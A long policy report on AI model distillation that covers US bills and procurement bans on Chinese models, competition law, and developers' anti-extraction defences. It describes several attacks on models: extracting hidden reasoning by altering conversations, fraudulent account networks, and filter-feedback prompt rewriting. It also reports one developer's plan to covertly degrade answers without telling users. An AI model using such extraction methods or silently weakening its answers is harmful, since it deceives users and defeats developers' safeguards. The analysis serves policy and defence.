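The sponsors' best hope was the annual defence bill. Just Security had expected Congress might add the committee's export control measures to it. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). After the Nvidia scandal, members of both parties wanted to add restrictions on chips, but Lau and colleagues do not include the Model Theft Act among the four bills they name in connection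 with this effort. Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reported that negotiators were still working on the final text after Thanksgiving, so they could still add the Act.

A milder bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, appeared in October, sponsored by Republican Pat Harrigan and Democrat George Whitesides. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Johnson (2026) explains in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that the institute would first have to define a distillation attack. Harrigan told Johnson that China could stay six to twelve months behind the United States for 5 to 10 per cent of the cost. Voluntary standards might make copying harder, but they would not punish a company that succeeds.

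Both bills will expire if Congress doesn't pass them before the session ends in early January. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress. The unanimous committee vote in April suggests that a reintroduced Model Theft Act could win support from both parties.

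## Excluding distilled models from government use

Congress barred the Pentagon from using DeepSeek in December 2025, before anyone had introduced the Model Theft Act. Such a ban is the last measure a government can take against a distilled model, because by then the training is over and the model may already be on other people's computers.

Neither the developer nor a government can switch off an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, but a government can still decide what its own staff may run and what its suppliers may sell to it. An open-weight model is a set of files. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model from the Shanghai experiment takes up about 144 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which fits on a portable drive. It runs without contacting Alibaba, so if Alibaba withdrew it, everyone who had downloaded it could still use, copy and rename it.

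### The bans already in force

The Pentagon's ban is in section 1532 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026. It covers AI from DeepSeek, from High Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, and from "covered nations", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Defence procurement law uses that term for China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Pentagon must also remove covered AI already on its systems and devices, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). The same act bars intelligence agencies from using DeepSeek, according to Tech Policy Press's *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions*.

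It is less clear how strictly section 1532 treats other Chinese developers. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, a summary in the AI law database AGORA, applies the term "covered artificial intelligence" only to DeepSeek, High Flyer and High Flyer's associates. The summary puts companies that are on certain government lists or under foreign influence in a separate category. A contractor that uses Qwen would need to check which duties apply to that category.

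In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek technology from the IT systems of all federal civilian agencies, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). The order covers only DeepSeek, one of six Chinese companies that three US agencies had accused of distillation six weeks earlier. It leaves out MiniMax, whose campaign was far larger than DeepSeek's by Anthropic's count.

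China's Commerce Ministry called the order discriminatory and said it disregarded the consensus between the two countries' leaders. The ministry promised to respond to anything that caused "substantive harm" to China's interests, Zhang (2026) reported in *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*, an article in the state-owned Global Times. The order itself probably does little such harm, since DeepSeek earns nothing when an agency downloads and runs its model.

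### Section 1651 and the China FIREWALL Act

The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to change the Pentagon's ban. Section 1651 of its defence bill for fiscal 2027 is titled "Improvements regarding guidance and prohibition on use of certain artificial intelligence", as listed in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). It would evidently amend section 1532, which has the same title without the first two words.

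The committee approved the bill 18 to 9 in June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. The House passed its own version 219 to 206 on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The next day, Senate leaders withdrew their motion to start debate on the committee's bill, according to BillTrack50. Negotiations were still unfinished in early December, leaving section 1651 a proposal, but their outcome will not affect section 1532, which is already law.

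The China FIREWALL Act of 2026 (H.R. 10670), a separate bill on the same subject, was introduced in the House on 1 October and has the same early-January deadline as the Model Theft Act.

### What counts as a derivative model

A ban that names developers is easy to evade if someone else can alter a barred model slightly and sell it as their own. Legislators can prevent this by also barring derivative models. A broad definition would cover distillation and three other ways of making one model from another:

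- Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on new examples.
- Quantisation stores each parameter less precisely to save space. At half a byte per parameter, the 144-gigabyte Qwen model shrinks to 36.
- Merging combines the parameters of two or more models, for instance by averaging them.

Fine-tuning, quantisation and merging all start from a copy of the barred model's parameters, but distillation requires only the model's outputs, and the student may share no parameters with the teacher. Including distillation therefore makes the definition much broader and much harder to enforce.

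The table compares how three bans would apply to three invented products. A company in Virginia fine-tunes Qwen2.5 to draft maintenance reports. A developer in California trains its own model from scratch but uses Kimi's answers for 2 per cent of the examples in the last stage of training. A company in Texas sells help-desk software that can send questions to either model. The first ban covers Chinese developers, the second extends the first to derivatives, and the third covers models that were distilled from American ones without permission.

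| Product | Ban on Chinese developers | Ban extended to derivatives | Ban on unauthorised distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia's fine-tune of Qwen2.5 | unclear, since the seller is American but most of the training was Alibaba's | barred | allowed, unless someone shows that Qwen2.5 was distilled without permission |
| California's model, partly trained on Kimi's answers | allowed | barred | allowed, unless Kimi was distilled and the ban also covers models trained on its answers |
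| Texas's help-desk software | depends on the model it calls and whether the ban covers software | barred whenever it calls either model, if the ban covers software | depends on the model it calls |

The definition needs a minimum. Without one, the California model would be barred over 2 per cent of its examples, and even a handful of Kimi's answers that the developer picked up from the web by accident would be enough to bar it. Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling would also be barred because of its Kimi data. Legislators could exempt accidental use and set a threshold for deliberate use, such as 5 per cent of the examples in any stage of training, though this would give developers a reason to stay just below the threshold.

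They must also decide whether a derivative of a derivative counts. If each model supplies training data to five others, a barred model such as Kimi would have 5 derivatives in the first generation, 25 in the second and 125 in the third. By then, few developers would know that their data originally came from Kimi.

A ban on acquiring barred models might miss the Texas software, which contains no model, if the company runs the model on its own servers and sends the agency only the answers. A ban on use would probably cover it, but the text should mention software explicitly. A fair rule would let the company keep selling agencies its product with the barred models switched off.

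Removal is also harder when a model is part of other software. An agency can quickly delete a chat app, but it may not know that its help-desk software calls Qwen until the supplier tells it. A rule requiring removal therefore has to start with an inventory and allow time to find a replacement. It also needs an exception for security testing, since government researchers have to run Chinese models to examine them for hidden flaws.

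### What proof of origin a contractor could give

An agency could check the seller's account of the Virginia product by comparing the model's parameters with Qwen's. Fine-tuning usually changes parameters only slightly, whereas the parameters of models trained separately from scratch do not match. The agency would need the parameter files, which a supplier that runs the model on its own servers may refuse to provide.

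Comparing parameters cannot show that the California model was trained on Kimi's outputs. The developer would have to produce its training records, which are only as complete as it chose to make them. Testing the model's answers might give some indication, but a company that only resells the model would have to rely on what the developer tells it.

Agencies would depend on signed declarations from contractors. Contractors have some reason to be truthful because the False Claims Act makes them liable for up to three times the government's loss if they knowingly deceive it, and ignoring obvious warning signs counts as knowing. A careful contractor will therefore declare only what it can check. It can name the model its product is built on, list the collections of model-written answers it deliberately used, and keep a log of which model answered each request, but it cannot make similar declarations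 about text collected from the web.

The Pentagon may soon have a reason to ask for such records anyway. Section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 act requires a security framework for the AI the Pentagon buys, and contractors will have to follow it. Ferraro (2026), in *CMMC For AI?*, explains that the framework covers a model's parameters and the data and methods used to develop it. It is meant to prevent problems such as data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data, but records of the data's source would also help establish a model's origin. Section 1652 of the Senate bill concerns an "artificial intelligence functional bill of materials", a term that suggests a list of a system's components.

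### Exclusion by nationality and exclusion because of distillation

The bans in force exclude models based on who made them. Neither section 1532 nor the Homeland Security order, as described, requires anyone to show that a model was distilled. The Pentagon would exclude a Chinese developer that had never queried Claude, because the developer is from a covered nation, but could still buy from an American start-up that secretly trained on Claude's answers.

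Adding distillation to a definition of derivatives would not change this, because it would exclude models trained on the answers of Chinese models, which is the reverse of what Anthropic and OpenAI complain about. IAPS's proposed ban on federal use of models from "entities of concern" also depends largely on nationality, because that term includes every company located in China.

A nationality rule is practical because a buyer can usually find out where a developer is based. It also addresses concerns unrelated to distillation, such as hidden behaviour in the model or pressure from Beijing on its developer. But it gives Chinese companies no reason to stop distilling, since they would still be excluded if they did.

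A rule based on distillation would give developers a reason to stop, but someone would have to prove distillation in each case. Congress could tie exclusion to the public list of attackers that the Model Theft Act would create, and readmit a company after a year without a new finding. Even so, the incentive would be weak for a developer that gives its model away and earns little from American agencies. If the government's main concern is security, a rule based on nationality makes more sense, but officials should not present it as a penalty for distillation.

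### Proposals to restrict commercial use

Chinese models are already part of well-known American products. Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* summarises the results of a seven-month investigation, published in November 2026 by the chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar. Airbnb told the committees that it uses Alibaba's models in customer support. DoorDash had approved and deployed several families of Chinese models. Anysphere built its main in-house model for Cursor, its coding tool, on a base model from Moonshot, so a customer who looked only at the seller's name would think the model was American.

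The chairmen want to ban Chinese models from government systems and from federal contract work. The contract-work ban would go further than a rule about what agencies buy. It would apply if a contractor's programmers used a Moonshot-based tool to write software for the Pentagon, even if the finished software contained no Chinese model.

A ban limited to government purchases may not change much in the private market. Suppose a company's product runs on Qwen and earns $40 million a year from private customers and $2 million from agencies. Replacing Qwen for everyone would cost $3 million a year, while a separate version for agencies would cost $500,000. The company would make the separate version and keep Qwen in the product it sells to private customers. If the separate version cost more than $2 million, the company would stop selling to the government.

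Two of the chairmen's recommendations would affect companies and local governments that sell nothing to federal agencies. One would remove Chinese models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, such as the electricity grid. The other would stop recipients of federal cybersecurity grants from spending the money on these models. The grant condition would be easy to enforce because auditors already check how recipients spend the money, but it would have little effect on the use of models that can be downloaded for free. Enforcing the infrastructure rule would require inspectors who can tell which model a control system uses.

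In May, Senators Rick Scott and Tom Cotton introduced the *Blocking CCP Spy Tech Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which could also lead to limits on private use. It would require a review of the security risks of communications equipment and services from certain companies. An AI service accessed over the internet might count as a communications service, but a model that runs entirely on a company's own computers probably would not.

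A general ban would be the hardest to enforce, since a programmer can run a downloaded model without anyone noticing. Fedasiuk describes two camps in Washington. One wants to restrict Chinese models or ban them from American infrastructure, partly because of the theft allegations. The other is mostly software engineers who rely on these models and deny that anything improper happened. He sides with neither, and says officials have so far supported open-source software while trying to punish covert extraction. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, likewise found in October that the United States was combining procurement bans, technical defences and support for American alternatives instead of imposing a blanket ban.

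### Subsidising American open-weight models

The two chairmen concluded that the United States lacks open-weight models that match the Chinese ones on price and performance. If they are right, an agency that gives up Qwen has to pay more or accept a weaker model. It could use a closed American model, but could not download it and adapt it on its own computers.

The economic argument for a subsidy is that a developer captures little of the value of a model it gives away. Suppose a model costs $200 million to train and saves American users $500 million, but the developer earns only $80 million from hosting and support. The developer will not train it, although doing so would leave the country $300 million better off. A subsidy of a little over $120 million would make the project profitable for the developer.

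The figures are hard to know in advance, and some developers release open-weight models without public money. OpenAI published gpt-oss and Thinking Machines Lab published Inkling, so a subsidy might pay for models that companies would have released anyway. Chinese developers could also download a subsidised model and train their own on its answers, which would be legal under a permissive licence. Public money could then support the distillation that worries the government, though American agencies would have an alternative to Qwen.

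The government could also support American developers as a customer. Section 1646 of the Senate bill would have the Pentagon offer more models on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, with particular attention to small businesses. The Pentagon would have until 15 September 2027 to submit a four-year strategy with yearly targets. Buying from a developer carries less risk of paying for a model that nobody wants, but the section does not require the models to be open-weight, so the money could go to closed ones. If Congress also adopts a broad definition of derivatives, small developers that used Kimi's answers to save money could not sell to the platform.

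## Weighing the costs to competition and open research

A start-up can train a small model cheaply on the outputs of a closed American model or an open-weight one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid using their models' outputs to train competing models. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and a start-up that trained on their outputs could lose government customers if Congress adopted a broad ban on derivatives. Together, these restrictions could leave a start-up with few good models to learn from, even though neither is meant to stop companies that use no false names.

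### Who bears the costs

Suppose a company in Lisbon wants to sell a chatbot that answers questions about Portuguese law, and needs 50,000 examples to train it. A closed model could write them for $1,000, assuming two cents each, while lawyers charging $20 an example would cost $1 million. An open-weight model would be about as cheap as the closed one, so the company would lose only the difference in quality between the two models because of the ban. That difference may be small for everyday questions and large for difficult ones. OpenAI doesn't have this problem, because it can train a small model on the answers of its own large one.

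Open research projects also use distillation. Nathan Lambert, who worked on open models at the Allen Institute for AI, writes in *The distillation panic* on Interconnects that the institute distilled its Olmo models from a mix of open and closed models. He adds that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models derive largely from Chinese open-weight models.

Lambert also describes longer chains, such as a developer using GPT to write training examples for a small model that turns PDFs into clean text. The developer runs that model over a huge collection of documents and trains a third model on the result. Lambert asks whether the third model is distilled from GPT. It would be hard to call it a copy, since it learns mostly from text that people wrote, but a lawyer reading OpenAI's ban might still hesitate to approve it.

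Lambert says closed developers have largely not enforced their training bans against such projects, and he knew of only one prominent case of restricted corporate accounts before the recent Chinese ones. So far, the bans have affected academics mainly by creating uncertainty, especially at universities with cautious lawyers. That could change as developers rely more on automatic detection, which can flag harmless projects that a busy legal department would overlook. OpenAI and Anthropic have given some researchers free API credits, but credits alone don't exempt researchers from a training ban.

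Developers of open-weight models also face suspicion. IDC (2026), a market research firm, argues that a good open model should not be presumed to come from unauthorised distillation, since public research and better training methods can produce similar abilities. In *6 months to live for open models*, Lambert (2026) warns that policy could make open models a "permanent second class citizen". He had earlier estimated that replacing the Chinese models researchers rely on would take more than six months, and that many researchers would by then have moved to closed platforms or other subjects.

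Customers in countries that AI providers refuse to serve may turn to proxies, some of which secretly substitute a cheaper model. This also affects research elsewhere, because some of the papers that Zhang and colleagues linked to these proxies may report results for models their authors never used.

### Whether training bans protect the leading firms

Critics argue that a ban on training competing models preserves the lead of developers that already have strong models. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) argues that lawful distillation can help prevent a few companies with unusual amounts of computing power and user data from dominating AI.

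The evidence on concentration differs by market. *The A.I. Boom Is Following a Familiar Script*, a report by the consultancy Fideres, puts the combined share of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini at around 85 per cent of consumer use in 2025 and 91 per cent in 2026. Among programmers who buy through the aggregator OpenRouter, however, Chinese models had by early September recorded more weekly use than American ones for 19 weeks in a row, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-owned Global Times. OpenRouter's figures omit customers who buy directly from a developer, so they probably overstate the Chinese share, but they show that the leading American firms face real competition for some customers, much of it from open-weight models.

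The main reply is that somebody has to pay for the teacher model. Volunteers can write open-source software by giving their time, but training a large model also takes expensive hardware and energy. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, the computer scientist Artzi argues that if the distillation claims are true, open models are largely "hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp".

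Distillation's effect on a developer's incentive to train a model depends on how much income distilled rivals take. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and would earn its developer $1.5 billion without those rivals. If they take a fifth of that income, the developer still earns $1.2 billion and has a reason to train the model. If they take 40 per cent, it earns $900 million, which is less than the training cost, and no longer has that reason.

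Sokhansanj answers that the leading developers have themselves benefited from open-source software, published research and their users' data. That is a good argument against giving them unlimited protection, but they would still need to fund their next models. Lambert relays another reply from the investor Kevin Xu, who thinks relying on distillation may keep Chinese companies from learning the techniques they would need to overtake American ones. If Xu is right, preventing distillation would give the United States a short-term lead but a stronger competitor later.

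The investment argument is much stronger against a company that sells a close substitute for Claude a few months after its release than against the Lisbon company, but a ban on all competing models applies equally to both.

### What courts and competition authorities have said

An American company can usually choose its customers. LinkedIn tried to stop hiQ, a data company, from collecting public profiles. In 2020 a federal court in California rejected hiQ's antitrust claims, although hiQ kept an injunction on other grounds. Henderson and Lemley think a challenge to particular conditions of sale would be more promising, because courts are warier of a company that sells only to customers who promise not to compete. In *Crowder v. LinkedIn* (2024), a court refused to dismiss a complaint alleging that LinkedIn gave better API access to companies that had made such promises.

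The Lisbon company would still have to show that the developer had enough market power to harm competition. The developer could argue that customers can switch to its rivals, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have similar bans, so switching wouldn't help. Similar terms are not illegal if each company adopted them independently. Winning might not help the Lisbon company, since the developer could respond by refusing to serve it at all, which the law more readily allows.

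Competition authorities have raised concerns that could apply to training bans, but they did not rule on one in the statements and cases described here. The concerns of Britain's Competition and Markets Authority about large AI models included refusal to supply and unfair terms, according to Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Decoding competition concerns in generative AI* (2025). Japan's Fair Trade Commission went further, writing in a note published as OECD's *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025) that a company with a strong position in computing power, data or skilled staff may break antimonopoly law if it restricts access in a way that shuts out rivals. A model's answers might count as data, but the commission did not discuss them.

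The closest recent case concerns WhatsApp. In October 2025 its owner, Meta, changed its terms to bar businesses from using WhatsApp's API if their main service was an AI chatbot, as TLT's *AI chatbots and competition law* explains. The European Commission opened proceedings in December. Meta replaced the ban with a fee, but the Commission provisionally found that the fee might also exclude rivals, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Competition law meets AI*.

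A training ban likewise keeps competitors from using an API for their own products. But the Commission's case depends on Meta's possible dominance in messaging, and a chatbot company has no other way to reach people inside WhatsApp. It would be harder to show that any one developer dominates the supply of model answers. The Commission may eventually examine the question, since its top antitrust official said in March 2026 that enforcers were also looking at the models underlying AI products (Koenig, 2026, *EU Antitrust Officials Targeting 'Entire AI Stack'*).

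### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with limits on four kinds of request. If its filters flagged a request as related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, the weaker Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. The fourth limit covered requests for help developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them. Fable still answered these requests, but Anthropic made the answers less useful without telling the user.

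Anthropic disclosed the fourth limit in the 319-page system card, which describes the model's safety tests, but not in its launch announcement. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), an essay written the next day, quotes the full passage. Anthropic planned to weaken the answers by changing the user's prompt, steering the model's internal calculations or slightly retraining it. The company wanted to avoid speeding up developers whose safeguards might not match the power of their models. It noted that its terms already forbade using Claude to develop competing models, and that a technical limit would restrain the people most willing to break those terms.

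Anthropic expected the limit to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. That share is small overall, but the effect on an AI research group could be large. If the affected organisations sent 1 per cent of all traffic, for example, the limit would weaken about one in 33 of the answers they received.

Researchers objected within hours. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) reports that Lambert called the secret loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety was an excuse for monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own frontier research while holding back others. According to the essay, almost none of the safety researchers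 its author had spoken to could tell whether their work would trigger the limit, so they hesitated to use Fable at all.

Anthropic reversed the policy by 10 June and apologised, saying it had "made the wrong tradeoff". Opus 4.8 would now visibly answer the flagged requests, and API customers would receive a reason for each refusal. Two days later Anthropic took Fable offline under the Commerce Department's order, so most users had little chance to see the change before July.

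According to the company's explanation, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, people can probe a visible limit to find its boundaries, so it has to be sturdier and takes longer to build. A hidden limit can be narrower and catch fewer honest users. This explanation has some merit. The essay describes an automated attack, published by Britain's AI Security Institute, that keeps rewriting a prompt according to whether the filter flagged the last version, and an attacker who gets no notice lacks that feedback.

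Anthropic also warned that the visible version might stop more harmless requests. One reader of the essay soon described such a case. Opus 4.8 took over while he was checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper, and he said the work was still so good that he wouldn't have known without the notice. A visible limit may give the weaker model to more researchers with honest aims, but they can report the mistake, use another model or mention the switch in their results. If the limit is hidden, every researcher working near the subject has to wonder whether a bad answer was deliberate.

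Hiding the fact that answers have been weakened may also hinder researchers more than distillers. Another reader expected Chinese developers to recognise weakened answers after a few hours of study, though a third doubted that anyone who had never seen Fable's full ability could do so. A distiller with thousands of accounts can at least send the same problem through several of them and compare the answers, which a doctoral student with one account can't do. In September, US agencies advised developers to secretly alter the answers sent to suspected distillers, a method with the same weakness. Altering answers is easier to justify for an account that the developer has already tied to a fraudulent campaign than for everyone who asks about a certain subject.

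### The charge of a double standard

Critics accuse American developers of hypocrisy, and their oldest complaint is that these developers trained their own models on other people's work without asking. *You've Stolen Data Too* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Elon Musk responded to Anthropic's February disclosure by alleging that Anthropic had itself used stolen training data. Futurism made much the same point about Google, which has collected text from across the internet without paying copyright holders.

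Lichtenberg recounts that in September 2025 Anthropic settled a lawsuit by authors for $1.5 billion, or around $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. In June, the judge had ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not. Applied to distillation, this distinction between how material is obtained and whether a model may learn from it would condemn the use of 24,000 fraudulent accounts but not the training itself.

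A developer can reply that its customers agreed to a training ban, whereas it had no contract with the authors whose work it trained on. But Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025, alleging that it collected users' posts in breach of Reddit's user agreement. Anthropic denies wrongdoing. If it argues that website terms do not prevent it from training on what it finds there, it will have difficulty arguing that its own terms should be strictly enforced.

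Consumers could complain about a similar imbalance. Birhane (2026) examined the terms of six generative AI services from a European consumer's perspective and found the known problem that services train on customers' data by default. Consumers may therefore help improve a model whose answers they cannot use to train a competing one, though business customers usually get better terms.

According to Chen and Li, China's Commerce Ministry claimed in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. This is not comparable to adversarial distillation when the model's licence allows it, as Moonshot's did.

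The ministry has a better example in xAI. At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology. Musk said AI companies generally distil one another, and when pressed for a yes, he answered "Partly". xAI's own enterprise terms forbid distillation. Yet the September advisory named only Chinese companies, and the Model Theft Act would penalise only foreigners. Musk did not admit to using false accounts, an important difference from the Chinese campaigns. Because that difference concerns how the companies got access, American officials would have a stronger case if they complained about fraud and said less about distillation.

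Lambert wants developers to be able to stop jailbreaking and abuse of their APIs. He thinks people should use those terms instead of "distillation attacks", which gives a standard research method a bad name.

### Designs that would cost less

Lawmakers could spare most researchers by targeting people who use false identities or evade blocks, as Maldonado proposes for the Model Theft Act. Sokhansanj would likewise use computer misuse law against people who get around a ban, and opposes any new property right in a model's answers, which would bind even people who never agreed to the developer's terms. Rules based on fraud would not cover a Chinese developer's subsidiary that buys answers under its own name, so the teacher model's developer would have to rely on its contract with that customer.

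Developers could also let customers train on a limited number of answers without asking permission. A limit of 100,000 a year would separate most of the small projects from the alleged campaigns.

| Collection | Size | Within a limit of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai researchers' o1 answers | about 5,000 | yes |
| Stanford's Alpaca | 52,000 | yes |
| DeepSeek, as alleged by Anthropic | over 150,000 | no |
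| Moonshot, as alleged by Anthropic | over 3.4 million | no |
| OpenOrca, a volunteer project | about 4.2 million | no |
| MiniMax, as alleged by Anthropic | over 13 million | no |

OpenOrca would exceed the limit, so large open projects would still need permission. The limit would also permit the Shanghai experiment, even though that experiment improved a competitor's model. Distillers split their traffic across accounts, so the developer would have to apply the limit to each verified organisation and its affiliates as a whole.

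A research exemption could cover the larger projects. The developer might approve a named team, agree on a limit to the number of answers it collects, and restrict who receives the raw data. Publication is harder to handle because projects like Olmo exist to release their models and data, which competitors can then download. A developer could allow publication only when the student model is far weaker than its current models, or lift the ban on training with answers from models it has already replaced. Either option would give a serious competitor little, though researchers studying the newest abilities would have to wait.

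Appeals would help honest customers whom detection systems flag by mistake. In the earlier example of a detector that flags 90 distillers' accounts and 198 honest ones, reviewing all 288 for half an hour each would take 144 hours, or about a month of one employee's time, which is a small expense for a large developer. But if the operators of a campaign with 25,000 fraudulent accounts appealed every closure, the reviews would take 12,500 hours, and the operators would learn from detailed explanations what to change. The developer could therefore offer a full review only to customers who verify their identity, and give a general reason, such as "suspected extraction", without revealing the evidence.

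## Judging whether the measures reduce extraction

Measures meant to reduce how much distillers collect also burden honest customers with training bans, identity checks and wrongly blocked requests. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each reported a large fall in extraction from their models. But they measured different things, and neither figure shows how much weaker the next student model will be.

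### What to measure and who has the data

| Measure | Who has the data | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs collected | each developer, for its own platform | extraction that the developer doesn't recognise |
| Cost per output to the distiller | distillers; researchers can estimate it from proxy prices | sellers that substitute cheaper models |
| Time between a teacher's release and a comparable student | anyone who can test both models | chip supply, release schedules, training aimed at benchmarks |
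| Harm to legitimate customers | developers, from blocks and appeals; the customers themselves | customers who leave without complaining |

A developer can count only the extraction it recognises. Suppose distillers take 100 million tokens a week and the developer recognises 90 million of them. New defences cut the recognised extraction to 1 million tokens but don't affect the other 10 million. The developer would report a fall of 99 per cent, although total extraction had fallen by only 89 per cent.

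Higher costs are more likely to deter distillers that need more exchanges. At an assumed two cents per exchange, the 150,000 exchanges DeepSeek allegedly collected would have cost $3,000. If only one attempt in 100 still worked, the same number of exchanges would have cost $300,000, which a company training a large model could pay. The cost of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would rise from $260,000 to $26 million, which might deter it.

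The time a student takes to catch up matters most to governments, but it is the hardest of the four to interpret. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (February 2026) warns that Chinese developers approach benchmarks differently, which makes their models look closer to American ones than they are. There are also few releases to compare. If earlier students took four, eight, five and seven months to match their teachers, an eight-month lag under a new policy would be no evidence that the policy worked.

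### Anthropic's measures of autumn 2026

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) cites "early evidence" that distillers were harvesting around 90 to 99 per cent less data. The figure refers to reasoning traces. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes Anthropic's estimate as 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens extracted than before.

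Part of the defence limits where Claude's reasoning can be used. Anthropic's API gives customers this reasoning in encrypted form, and their software sends it back with the next request so that Claude has the full context. Distillers had found ways to make Claude reveal the reasoning in plain text. On its newest models, Anthropic now rejects many requests in which someone has altered the conversation before the reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* adds that on four models, only the account that created a piece of reasoning, or a linked account, can use it. A distiller whose account Anthropic has closed therefore can't easily keep using the same material from another account. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* explains that Anthropic also stops older models with weaker safeguards from reading newer models' reasoning.

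Anthropic also uses a two-stage classifier to detect attempts to extract reasoning. The company describes it as "roughly as robust as those that prevent Claude from helping build bioweapons" and says it wrongly flags less than 0.1 per cent of harmless cases. ANI reported that persistent abusers face bans, usage caps and charges for blocked queries. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after a campaign began.

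The measures also burden honest customers. Many programs shorten long conversations by rewriting the earlier part, and these now get an error unless their developers change them. Customers can choose to have the reasoning removed instead, but Claude may then produce many more tokens, which they pay for. According to the French technology site Clubic, Anthropic has also billed for some blocked requests that produced no answer since 24 September, even when the customer was legitimate.

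Anthropic says it gave up trillions of tokens of paid traffic. At an assumed average price of $5 per million tokens, giving up ten trillion tokens would cost $50 million. An executive expected the ownership rule of September 2025 to cost more, in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

No independent auditor has confirmed the 90 to 99 per cent figure, which covers only Anthropic's own platform. KultureGeek reports that Anthropic had not yet seen an extremely sophisticated and persistent attempt against the new defences, and Anthropic does not know how long they will hold.

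Anthropic could strengthen its claim with data it already has. On Claude Opus 5.5 and three other models, the rule against altering conversations applies only to API accounts opened since 31 August. Anthropic can therefore compare new and old accounts using the same model in the same weeks. If extraction fell among new accounts and rose among old ones, distillers probably bought or revived older accounts. The comparison would be imperfect, since Anthropic started with new accounts because they had the most abuse.

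### Why most blocks can be wrong

A filter with a very low error rate can still block more legitimate requests than malicious ones, because legitimate requests are far more common. Suppose a developer receives 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are malicious. A filter that catches 99 per cent of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 0.1 per cent of the rest would block 990 malicious requests and about 10,000 legitimate ones.

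| | Requests | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 1,000 | 990 |
| Legitimate | 9,999,000 | about 10,000 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | about 11,000 |

Only 9 per cent of the blocks are correct. If the developer charged for blocked requests, honest customers would pay for about ten times as many of them as distillers would. During a large campaign, with 100,000 malicious requests among the 10 million, the same filter would stop 99,000 malicious requests and about 9,900 legitimate ones, so 91 per cent of its blocks would be correct.

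The developer therefore shouldn't close an account because of one blocked request, but waiting for several from the same account may not work either. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* describes 16,000 requests meant to extract OpenAI's hidden reasoning in July 2026. They came from more than 4,000 users, an average of about four each. OpenAI was not sure that a single operator was behind them all.

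Linking the accounts gives the developer much better evidence. Suppose 100 accounts share a few payment cards and send four requests each. If the users are honest, the filter should wrongly block fewer than one of their 400 requests on average. If a distiller controls the accounts and only a tenth of the requests are malicious, the filter should block about 40. A developer that sees 40 blocks in the group can be fairly confident that something is wrong, even though most of the accounts have had no requests blocked.

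The calculation assumes that the filter's mistakes are unrelated, which is not always true. A company that writes maths lessons might ask Claude to show every step of its working, and the filter could wrongly flag hundreds of its requests for the same reason. Someone should still check what the accounts are doing before closing them all.

### OpenAI's figures and what students learn without the reasoning

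On 20 November, OpenAI reported results from its own tests, in which automated attackers tried to extract hidden reasoning from its models. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that the success rate for extracting reasoning from an earlier request fell from 54.0 per cent against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards to 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 per cent, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

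An attacker needs about two attempts to obtain one trace at a success rate of 54 per cent, and about 500 at 0.2 per cent. If OpenAI closed each account after 100 attempts and a new identity cost $10, the identities alone would cost $50 per trace at the lower rate.

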